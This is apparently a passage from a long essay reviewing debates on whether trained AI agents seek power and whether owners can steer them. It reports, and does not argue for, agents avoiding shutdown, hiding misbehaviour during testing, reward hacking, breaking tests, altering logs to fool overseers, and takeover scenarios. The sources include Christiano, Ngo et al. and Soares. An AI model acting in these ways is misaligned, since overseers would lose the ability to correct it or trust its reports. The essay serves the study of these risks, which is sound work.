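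Seeking power is also not always the best move. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first move is optimal only one time in three. The same numbers arise if one road leads to a village, where an agent can settle or continue to a fork between two towns, and another road goes straight to the fork. Going to the village keeps all three places open, but it is a detour for an agent that likes one of the towns best.

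### From open options to money

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) comes closer to a result about money. Tarsney models agents that make a finite series of choices, some with uncertain results, and maximise the expected value of the final outcome. He assumes almost nothing about their goals except that they are not indifferent between all outcomes.

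Suppose an agent can attempt one of three projects. It has a 50 per cent chance of completing the project it picks if it has £1,000, and a 60 per cent chance if it has £2,000. In each case, the remaining probability is split evenly between completing the other two. The extra money improves the agent's prospects whichever project it prefers. Tarsney proves that when one position widens the range of achievable prospects in every direction like this, an agent with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly prefer it. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

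He admits that treating money this way involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A shop that signs a ten-year lease gains premises but loses cash, and whether this gives it more power depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney shows that no general ranking by power can settle every such choice, so knowing that power is useful often does not help predict what an agent will do. It helps more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have given up very little to get there.

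So the argument predicts least about agents that run ordinary businesses. The previous section's argument applies better to them, because training on profit rewards making money directly. Instrumental convergence predicts more about something like Christiano's automated companies once they have become far more powerful than their owners and the police.

### Does it apply to trained agents?

Training makes many small adjustments to a policy, and these need not produce an optimal one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a decision. Roughly, the procedure is "retargetable" if rearranging the settings can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has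 n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the savings example, n is 3.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it train an agent that leaves. An algorithm that can explore further might train an agent to stay because a key is worth more than a sword, but it would train the agent to leave if the two values were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that once they are good enough, they will train agents that seek power in the real world for most reward settings. On this view, the agents of the time did not resist being switched off, because they were not yet able to.

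But their definition of "retargetable" is very broad. It includes a procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three possible endings at random, which avoids the ghost two times in three without having any goal. The theorem therefore describes how often outcomes occur across many possible settings, and it can apply to an agent that doesn't aim for power. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases in which the result would not be worrying, such as when the agent's goals match people's interests.

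Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training directly. They assume the agent ends up with a random one of the many goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. This goal need not be the one its designers rewarded. The agent then meets a situation completely unlike its training, in which it can either shut down or carry on. Training did not fix the rewards in this new situation, so every way of rearranging them is equally compatible with what the agent learned. If carrying on lets the agent reach any of n states that it can keep returning to, and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

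The setting makes this result easier to get. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, and no reward is negative, so it never has a reason to shut down to avoid something worse. The result depends even more on the assumption that training chooses at random among compatible goals. Real training favours some goals over others, and designers try to influence which ones. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed.

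In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", cited in a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, Turner argued that capable reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce agents that try to maximise reward. In his view, reward changes the network during training, and so affects its later behaviour, but does not ensure that the agent keeps seeking reward in new situations. If he is right, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions does not directly show what trained agents will do. An experiment with a simple video game shows how far an agent's trained behaviour can differ from the optimal behaviour.

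### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known is the coin experiment mentioned earlier, which uses the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach the coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. The levels varied a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps.

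Langosco and his co-authors then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did only slightly better than an agent that could not see the coin would have. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way, which suggests that chance does not determine which of the compatible goals an agent learns.

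The agent had not learned the goal "reach the end" either. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A second network, called a critic, had guided the agent's learning during training by estimating how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference. So two parts of one system had learned different wrong goals. The theorems assume that an agent has a single reward function, which may not be true even of an agent this simple.

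Their experiment with keys and chests, mentioned earlier, bears more directly on money. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was already carrying. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were useful only for opening chests. A shop agent trained when cash was short might similarly learn to accumulate cash without any plan for using it.

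The failure was easy to reduce in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The failure was harder to reduce in a maze, where the agent learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese. It kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training. Designers also need to know which feature to vary. An owner who had never thought about rain would not think to train her agent on a street where people come into the shop only to shelter.

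The agents were small networks trained to play simple games, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often goals misgeneralise in today's systems. None of the agents tried to gain influence over anyone.

### Why training might select for influence

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes how training could produce agents that seek influence. Christiano is concerned with anything that tends to expand its own influence, and gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as examples. Training tries out a very large number of policies and refines the ones that score well. Once policies understand the world well enough, those that seek influence will also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. The owner can't tell these policies from ones that do what she wants by looking at the score, because both score highly.

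Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many goals could lead a policy to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match the intended one. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so it might find one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If that policy's representation of the goal is still imperfect by then, making it seek influence a little more would improve its score just as well as correcting the representation. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He considered it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

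An influence-seeking system would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and straightforward, it does best by seeming that way too. People could detect it only if they understood some things better than it did, and they would lose that advantage once AI systems could outthink them. They would then need other AI systems to check it, but training might have made those seek influence as well.

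In the early stages of Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company disappears with its money. The main danger comes later, when society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. The systems then have less reason to keep behaving well, and a war or natural disaster could set off a series of failures. Such a failure could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out.

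This account doesn't depend on how modern AI training works. The same selection could occur if engineers improved an automated company by trial and error. The account also doesn't require the theorem about most reward functions, only that training tries some influence-seeking policies. Those policies must understand their situation and plan well enough to earn a high score now in order to gain influence later, and we can only guess how common they would be.

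Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe in more detail how such policies might arise. They consider a model that first learns to predict large amounts of data and then goes through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its behaviour. They trace the danger through four steps:

1. People sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. In one experiment, raters rewarded a robot claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like a grasp.
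2. As the model learns more about how people train and check it, it can exploit their mistakes only where they are unlikely to notice.
3. It comes to plan towards goals of its own that differ from the intended ones and apply well beyond the tasks it trained on.
4. It pursues these goals by acquiring resources, spreading copies of itself and avoiding shutdown, and it hides this during training and testing.

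Punishing bad behaviour can make the second step worse. If people catch and penalise crude cheating, what remains may be honest work or cheating they have not noticed, and it is hard to tell which. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection alone produced this behaviour, so the organisms did not need to understand anything.

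They also point out that greater ability can make a wrong goal more harmful. An agent might use one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions usually help, but if the judging model is biased, they make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong result. So better customer forecasts would not make a shop agent safer if it was trying to fill the shop instead of running it well.

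The third step is the least certain. An agent that misjudges one kind of task might have no broad goal, only habits that work badly in unfamiliar places, such as running right in CoinRun. Ngo and colleagues urge caution about reasoning about things that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised. Their March 2025 revision added newer evidence, mostly about reward hacking and models' knowledge of their own situation. That evidence supports the first two steps more than the last two. Whether trained agents take resources that nobody gave them is a separate, empirical question.

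### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad examines an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as well as the theorem by Turner and his co-authors. He raises five challenges to using such results as evidence that AI will disempower humanity.

He calls the most basic problem "premise shifting". The theorems show that certain agents tend to keep options open or avoid shutdown, but people cite them for the much stronger claim that AI agents will seize control from humanity. Keeping options open might even be a reason not to seize control. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could close options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to deal with. This challenge succeeds against the claim about disempowerment, but it is weaker against the claim that agents would find money useful for most goals, which Tarsney's result partly supports.

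Thorstad's "wise fool" problem is that the models assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe how they think. Much as Turner did, he distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system works towards. A sophisticated agent could weigh many considerations, including reasons not to take power. But it could do this and still act against its owner's wishes, as clever employees often do, so the objection limits what the theorems prove without showing that owners could steer such agents.

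The theorems also assume almost nothing about what designers will do, an assumption Thorstad calls "designer neutrality". In the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe according to how much weight each region has. If the region where humans live has little weight, the agent takes resources from it. Thorstad replies that designers could give that region a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources to it. We can infer little about a carefully chosen reward function from one picked at random. The best answer to him is that owners can't fully write down what they want, as discussed in the previous section, but this has to be shown separately because the theorems don't establish it.

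Thorstad also asks for evidence of "threat durability", because some of the dangers might have simple fixes. He suggests that an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, then either multiply the action's value by that probability or ignore actions whose probability falls below a threshold. CoinRun gives him some support, since a small change in training had a large effect. But his fix works only if the agent makes these estimates honestly in unfamiliar situations and gives them their intended weight, and getting an agent to do that is a large part of steering it. The fix also covers only catastrophes, and an owner would object to many lesser actions, such as cheating a supplier.

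Finally, many of the theorems concern agents without moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad notes that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should assume that a far more capable system would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong. He accepts that such a system might understand this and still not care, but thinks that claim needs an argument. Christiano attempts one with his selection story, in which an influence-seeking agent would use its understanding of what people approve of to score well. The more hopeful view is that well-chosen rewards can produce the motives people want.

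### How much of the argument is left

Very little of this criticism applies to the claim that money, computing power and continued operation would help with most goals. The experiments with coins and keys also show that an agent can keep its skills after learning the wrong goal, and that it can come to value a useful resource for its own sake. An owner therefore has good reason not to treat an agent's skill at making money as evidence that it would spend the money as she wished.

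The prediction that most trained agents will seek power has much weaker support. It requires assumptions about which goals training produces, and in the theorems every goal simply counts equally. Some sceptics also argue that people seek power because evolution selected them for it, and that AI systems will have no such history. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers that the argument relies on the usefulness of power for reaching objectives, not on a comparison with humans. Carlsmith takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. No one was steering evolution toward creatures that avoid seeking power, whereas developers can try to train agents that way, and this may not be very hard. Tarsney also thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove reliably, and cites other philosophers who argue that agents built on language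 models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

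## The argument that an agent worth having is already steerable

Developers already train agents to behave well, and some researchers think this training works for much the same reasons that the agents are useful. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took a strong version of this view in their essay "AI is easy to control", predicting that even superhuman AI would stay much more controllable than humans. Byrnes (2023) disputed this in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and Belrose defended it in the comments.

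The hopeful case draws on four separate arguments, which concern what customers will pay for, what models learn from human text, how reward works, and how well values carry over to new situations. One of them can fail even if the others hold.

### What customers will pay for

If a shop owner tells her agent to order crisps and it orders umbrellas, she will stop paying for it. Companies that sell agents therefore compete to make them steerable as well as capable. On this argument, customers' complaints and lost sales are enough to close the gap between what agents can do and what their owners can get them to do, even if nobody worries about the distant future.

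A forum post, *Alignment and capabilities*, adds that steering and ability are hard to tell apart. People often define alignment as getting a system to do what its user intends, and users usually intend it to be good at something. A chess program that wins more games is both more capable and does more of what its owner wanted. The same method can also improve both. In 2018 Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having AI systems debate each other to keep them to human goals, and debate also made image classification more accurate.

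Chess is an easy case, though, because winning is all the owner wants and anyone can see who won. A shop owner can see the balance and the complaints, but she can't easily see whether the agent lied to a supplier. Customers punish sellers for the faults they find, so the market improves steering mostly where faults are easy to find. The AI researcher Sam Marks raised a related worry in a comment on Byrnes's post, that training an AI to produce work that looks good to human evaluators may teach it to slip in errors that lead them to score it too highly, or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. Customers are also evaluators, and most have less time and expertise than a developer's staff.

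An agent's usefulness may also reveal little about its motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares an agent that seeks reward over a whole episode with one that seeks it for a single action. The second might be less likely to try to take over, but the two behave alike in typical cases, "so they’re just as useful". A customer comparing the agents' results has no reason to choose the second.

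Customers can easily miss a rare fault. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI describes a hypothetical system that should supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one in certain storms. Suppose a shop agent cheats only in a situation that comes up one day in a thousand. An owner who tries it for 90 days has a 91 per cent chance of never encountering that situation. A thousand owners would encounter it about 90 times over the same period, so other customers would learn of the cheating if it were visible. Markets deal with rare faults in cars in a similar way. This works less well if the agent hides what it did, or if the situation arises only later, when many businesses already depend on the same agent.

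An agent can also be steerable by people other than its owner. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, and Belrose and Pope count jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI, since people use them to get what they want. Marks replied that a developer who wanted a model never to produce racist text, whatever anyone typed, has failed if a little effort produces some. Similarly, a shop agent that any customer can talk into an undeserved refund is very easy to steer, but this doesn't help its owner.

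### Why people might deploy an agent they cannot fully steer

Buyers may also knowingly use an agent they can't fully steer. Carlsmith's 2022 report gives several reasons to expect this, one of which is that whoever deploys an agent collects the profit, while other people may bear most of the harm. Suppose a company would gain £10 million by deploying an agent with a 1 per cent chance of doing £5 billion of damage. The expected damage is £50 million, so society should want the company to wait. But if the company has only £50 million to lose, its own expected loss is £500,000, so it can expect to profit by going ahead.

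Competition adds to the pressure, as Clarke also argued, and having more companies raises the risk that one will deploy a dangerous agent. If each of 20 companies independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Some owners will also misjudge their agents, because an agent that behaves well during testing may do so for reasons that no longer apply afterwards.

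The commercial argument could still hold if nobody could get useful work out of an agent without first solving the steering problem. But human businesses suggest that a poorly steered agent can be quite useful, since many firms make money from salespeople whose methods they prefer not to examine.

### What models learn from human text

The agent that ran past the coin began training with no concept of a coin. Today's most capable agents mostly begin as language models, which learn to predict large amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning. That writing includes many accounts of honest and crooked shopkeepers, so the model can distinguish "raise the balance" from "raise the balance without cheating anyone" before it starts work in the shop. Training then only has to connect its behaviour to that distinction.

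Belrose and Pope argue that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. They add that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. If so, steering an AI successfully early on would make it easier to keep it steered later.

In a later essay on whether AI motives will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection could not have made early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. AI systems have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He is also impressed that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour in the situations used for training and, to a fair extent, in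 new ones. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons that people recognise, such as finishing a task.

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count only the evidence that it is hard. They cite the example of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that behaved alarmingly in 2023, but do not treat the scarcity of similar incidents as a sign that alignment is easy. The complaint is fair, because the much larger number of ordinary conversations in which nothing went wrong is also evidence.

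An agent can understand what its owners want without being motivated by it, as a con artist understands what his victim wants. Carlsmith himself quotes an old summary of the problem, "the genie knows but doesn't care". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he will not take much comfort if language models come to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He observes that chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this gives no particular reason to think a chimp smart enough to understand evolution would be more willing than an equally smart squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of reproduction.

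Marks gives an example closer to current training. People reward a model by pressing a thumbs-up button, and during training they press it exactly when they are happy with an answer. The model's training text covers both happy people and buttons, so the model could learn to pursue either people's happiness or button presses, and neither goal seems much simpler than the other. Human text supplies the concept the owner hopes for, along with the unwanted alternatives.

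OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of whether training a model on documents about good behaviour is enough to make it behave well. Researchers gave a model extra training on either aligned or misaligned documents. The choice affected the model's behaviour in tests similar to that training, but the difference disappeared in more realistic tests of chat and agent work. This is an early result from one model, and OpenAI remains hopeful about other versions of the method. The result counts against the idea that good training documents will settle an agent's motives, and it gives little support to the fear that bad ones will corrupt them.

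How closely an agent must share human values depends on what its owner wants it for. An agent meant to run the world unsupervised would need almost exactly the right values. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for something easier, an agent that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue. Its reasons for turning them down need not resemble a human's. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for everyday use even though they make mistakes no person would make, and he thinks agents with odd motives might be reliable enough too.

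A shop owner might be satisfied with an agent that never forges an invoice, whatever its reasons. But if the agent also has a long-term goal, it may look for the most similar plan it has no scruples about, such as persuading a supplier to send a misleading invoice. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He thinks strange motives might stop an AI that is smarter than people from seeking power over them, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them.

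### What reward does to an agent

In his 2016 post about the company that maximises profit, Christiano wrote that people had no way to use reinforcement learning to "actually interpret and implement human wishes", only to optimise a reward that was concrete and easy to calculate. Alex Turner questioned this sentence in a comment on a later forum repost.

Turner was applying the view from his 2022 essay that reward changes an agent's network and need not describe what the trainer values. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat when it briefly lifts its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about this movement itself, but the treat strengthens a habit that leads to standing. Turner therefore asked whether wisely chosen rewards could produce a mind that carries out human wishes, even if no reward specified those wishes.

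This challenges the argument that training can't teach what owners can't score. The shop owner has no measure of honesty across her whole business. But she could set up a few dozen situations, such as a customer asking about a faulty kettle, and reward the agent for telling the truth in them. She would hope this builds a general habit of honesty without her having to write a formula for it.

Christiano replied that he did not think anyone knew how to pick rewards that would do this. He welcomed proposals if people argued for them or showed that they worked. By contrast, someone with an easily measured reward can already keep adjusting the policy until it scores well. He agreed with Turner that the resulting policy need not be trying to get reward. But he saw "a huge gap" between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects on an agent's thinking and saying that people know how to use them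 to implement human wishes.

Turner then explained that he had taken Christiano to mean nobody could find a practical method. He agreed that people did not yet know how, if that was all Christiano meant. He still thought a policy's score revealed relatively little about its internal workings.

So the two disagreed less than it first appeared. But even with a promising set of rewards, the shop owner can't see whether her agent is honest when nobody is checking, whereas the dog's trainer can see whether the dog is standing. Turner's method can produce the habit she wants, but she needs some other way to find out whether it worked.

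Belrose and Pope answer that developers have much better tools than parents or dog trainers. They call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read every number in the network and adjust those numbers directly during training. Developers also control all of the system's input. In the comments, Belrose added that developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, restore an earlier version and run many controlled experiments.

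Byrnes doubts that these tools give as much control as they seem to. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily erase it. A person can also work out something important about string theory while lying in bed, so controlling what a mind sees only partly controls what it thinks. And if an agent keeps learning after training, even reading the morning newspaper changes it, so the results of earlier experiments may no longer hold.

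Belrose replied that researchers can include this continued learning in their experiments and observe the results. She also pointed out that unstable learning damages abilities as well as values, so anyone who expects it to damage values more, and in a way that tests would miss, needs a specific argument. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares questioned the white box metaphor because having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. He thought researchers could probably work this out eventually, but their slow progress so far made him less hopeful.

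Alignment now seems much easier to Turner than it did in 2022. But he has become more concerned that language models could pursue reward as their main goal. He once argued that an agent was very unlikely to do this because it would have no concept of reward early in training. Language models already have that concept from the text they were trained on, so further training could strengthen an existing interest in reward. He now considers this outcome more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

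That result supports Turner's argument about what agents pursue, but it gives the shop owner less reassurance. Turner notes that other kinds of reward hacking are common, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. A model can do this even if reward is not its goal. Similarly, an agent that never tampers with the shop's accounts can still raise the balance in ways its owner would hate.

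### Whether values or skills carry over further

Belrose had asked for a reason to think that values are more fragile than skills. Beren Millidge argues for the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). A remark in a paper on training language models prompted the essay. The researchers conjectured that a reward model, which judges answers, usually generalises better than the policy that produces them. Millidge gives five reasons for thinking that judging is easier than doing:

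- Reward models are often small additions to a large model and get little training effort of their own, yet they work well.
- A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, whereas an agent has to explore and handle uncertainty in just the right way to reach a particular result.
- Many results in computer science show that checking is easier than producing. Verifying a proof, for example, takes much less work than finding one.
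- People are far better at criticising outcomes than at bringing them about, and few human problems come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Unlike a proof, which contains everything a checker needs, a shop's annual accounts leave out most of what the owner would want to know. Rejecting every unfamiliar plan is safe, but it gives up profits that a less cautious competitor will earn. In *What failure looks like*, skilled advisers arrange for investors to mistake a bad situation for a good one. And a two-year-old knows what she wants, which is different from knowing and caring about what her parents want.

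Millidge also accepts that a policy can discover weaknesses in a reward model if training optimises directly against it without restraint, especially if the policy is the more powerful of the two. Suppose a reward model rejects 999 bad plans in every 1,000 and wrongly approves one. If an agent proposes a single bad plan, the reward model will almost certainly reject it. If the agent searches through 1,000 bad plans for one that the reward model will approve, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, assuming that the errors are independent. The same error rate therefore gives the owner much less protection against an agent that searches for the reward model's mistakes.

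Soares argues that skills carry over further than goals do. He thinks many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because one simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this to a well that a learning system slides into from many directions. But he considers the system's goal a "free parameter", meaning that a good planner can have almost any goal, with nothing comparable pulling it towards what people want.

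He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. At first the systems pursue goals that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system's improved reasoning begins to work very well in areas far beyond its training, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over to those areas, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Soares calls this moment a "sharp left turn". His main precedent, like Christiano's, is human evolution, since people came to understand what evolution had selected them for and still invented condoms.

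Pope has criticised the comparison with evolution, and Carlsmith's point about concepts also weakens it, since an AI can know from the start what its trainers want. A more recent post from the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, makes a similar case that relies less on evolution and comes closer to the argument Belrose asked for.

The post describes a model that happened to learn from its training data that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. When the model later uses such an answer to design a bridge, the calculations won't fit together or the program will fail. A capable model notices, traces the mistake and stops relying on that instinct. It keeps finding errors in its skills this way as it works, even with no trainer watching.

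Suppose flawed training has taught a model both to be nice and to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this, but no program crashes as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. It might decide to stop making people dependent, to stop being nice, or to blend the two traits into something new. A model that wanted the values its trainers intended would correct itself, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire firmly enough to outweigh its others.

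The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Millidge mostly discusses how well a system can judge whether an outcome is good, and acknowledges not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that acts on learned habits as well as plans. Soares and the Goodfire post discuss what drives the agent's choices. A system could have excellent judgement about what people value and still not act on it. Millidge's reasons therefore make it more likely that an owner can get a good judge to train with, but they give much less assurance that the trained agent will apply the judge's standards when it decides what to do.

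The argument about self-correction is limited because some bad conduct gets corrected too. Cheated customers stop coming, and an agent that keeps asking its owner what she wants will find out about some of its mistakes. But these corrections work only while the agent needs its customers or listens to its owner. An agent with great market power would lose much of the correction from customers, and correction from the owner assumes that training has already succeeded to some degree.

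### What each side expects from training on long tasks

Suppose a developer takes a language model that behaves well and trains it at length to run simulated businesses for a year each, with the final balance as the reward. Belrose and Pope's arguments suggest that the model will keep its understanding of what owners want, and that developers can use tests and further training to keep its behaviour in line with that understanding. Its good behaviour should carry over to unfamiliar markets about as well as its business skill does. Any problems should be visible early and respond to correction. Each generation of controllable systems could then help people control the next, and Belrose and Pope expect this to continue to very high levels of ability. Marks said this last step was probably his biggest disagreement with them, and asked for a concrete proposal to support it.

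The Goodfire post gives reason to expect the opposite. Long tasks give agents more freedom to do things nobody foresaw, so developers find it harder to predict which motives will earn the highest score. An agent with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort wondering whether it should do the task at all, and lose out to an agent with a stranger motive that just does the task. On this view, more training of this kind will make the agent's business skills more robust and its good conduct less robust, first in situations where the score doesn't depend on good conduct.

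Both sides can expect an agent to make money and behave well while its owner is watching, so neither result would settle the matter. They disagree about unfamiliar situations where cheating would help the agent and the owner's checks don't reach. If the hopeful side is right, agents shouldn't cheat more often in these situations as they get better at making money. If the Goodfire post is right, they should cheat more often or hide it better. Soares's version is harder to test because he expects good results until abilities begin to generalise very widely. He concedes that people who doubt him now will likely keep doubting until it is too late, and says he finds this inconvenient.

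## The argument that owners can keep hold of agents they cannot fully steer

The argument is that owners can live with agents they cannot fully steer. A shop owner may never learn what her agent is working towards, but she might still get by if she can switch it off, change its reward and take anyone who cheats her to court. Employers already manage staff whose loyalty they doubt.

In Christiano's 2016 thought experiment about a company that maximises profit, shareholders may be able to capture the value the company creates as long as they keep effective control of its computing hardware and reward signal. Such companies will also probably benefit humanity, even if they reinvest all their profits, as long as existing laws and institutions can govern them.

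An owner who holds the hardware can stop the agent and keep what it has earned. If she controls the reward, she can also redirect the agent, for example by penalising a kind of cheating she has just discovered. The law mainly protects a company's customers and rivals. If the company grew too strong for the police but still obeyed its shareholders, the customers and rivals could lose that protection while the shareholders kept theirs.

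An owner can lose control of the reward without noticing. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. An agent might flatter the people who rate it, write code that breaks the tests they run, or change log files so that a result looks better in hindsight. At the extreme, it might replace the software engineers use to inspect a server remotely, so that they find nothing wrong. The owner would still enter the reward herself, but she would base it on evidence the agent had altered.

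### What economists know about hiring agents

People have long delegated work to others they could not fully watch. Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the work the agent. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, she may get less of what she wants, which economists call agency failure. The agent may also earn more than it would take to hire him, and the excess is an agency rent. For example, if a manager would run a shop for £30,000 but the owner pays him £33,000 because she can't tell how hard he works, he earns a rent of £3,000.

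In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson used this research to argue against Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He found it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to the work done. If an owner loses a tenth of what her agents could produce, she keeps £90,000 out of £100,000, and £900,000 out of £1 million. As Hanson read it, Christiano's story requires the losses to exceed the gains, leaving people worse off than before, even catastrophically. He knew of nothing in the research to support this.

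The research finds that delegation gets harder in some conditions, such as when agents can hide what they do, results are noisy or agents can easily coordinate with each other. It has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and their models still tend to produce modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better by choosing abler ministers.

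Hanson concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for that view. He also thought it was too early to work on the problem, and compared doing so to worrying about cars in the year 1000. This second argument is weaker now that companies sell AI agents whose behaviour people can study.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) put Hanson's objection to Christiano, who replied that his story did not need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich, leaving people to share the world with a wealthy competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People might keep getting richer while their share of influence over the future shrank. Principal-agent research does not cover this, because it measures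 what agents gain from a job, not what they later do with it. For example, an employee who saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer has not earned an unusual rent.

This answers the charge that Christiano's story contradicts the research, but it makes the size of the rents important, because AI systems that earn almost nothing for themselves will not get rich this way. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition could keep rents low, since an owner could auction the work among several identical agents and pick the cheapest to motivate. Copying an AI is also much easier than training another person. In the comments on their post, the writer Wei Dai argued that competition ought to remove the rents completely, and Carlier and Davidson replied that this would take near-perfect competition. If monitoring gets harder as agents take on more complex work, rents should rise. Identical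 copies may also find it easy to coordinate, which is one of the conditions on Hanson's own list.

The example of the young monarch is less reassuring than it looks, because economists have rarely studied principals who are less capable than their agents. Carlier and Davidson searched widely and found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. This research therefore does not show that very clever agents are safe for much less clever owners. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, pointed out that a principal who is unaware of a harmful action may pay her agent to take it. He thought economists seldom write about this because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

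Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce any contract. In his reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong argues that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would quickly notice if they could not enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. This is probably right for an agent that works in a shop and steals from the till, but it is less convincing for an agent that hides its abuses or that a business can no longer do without.

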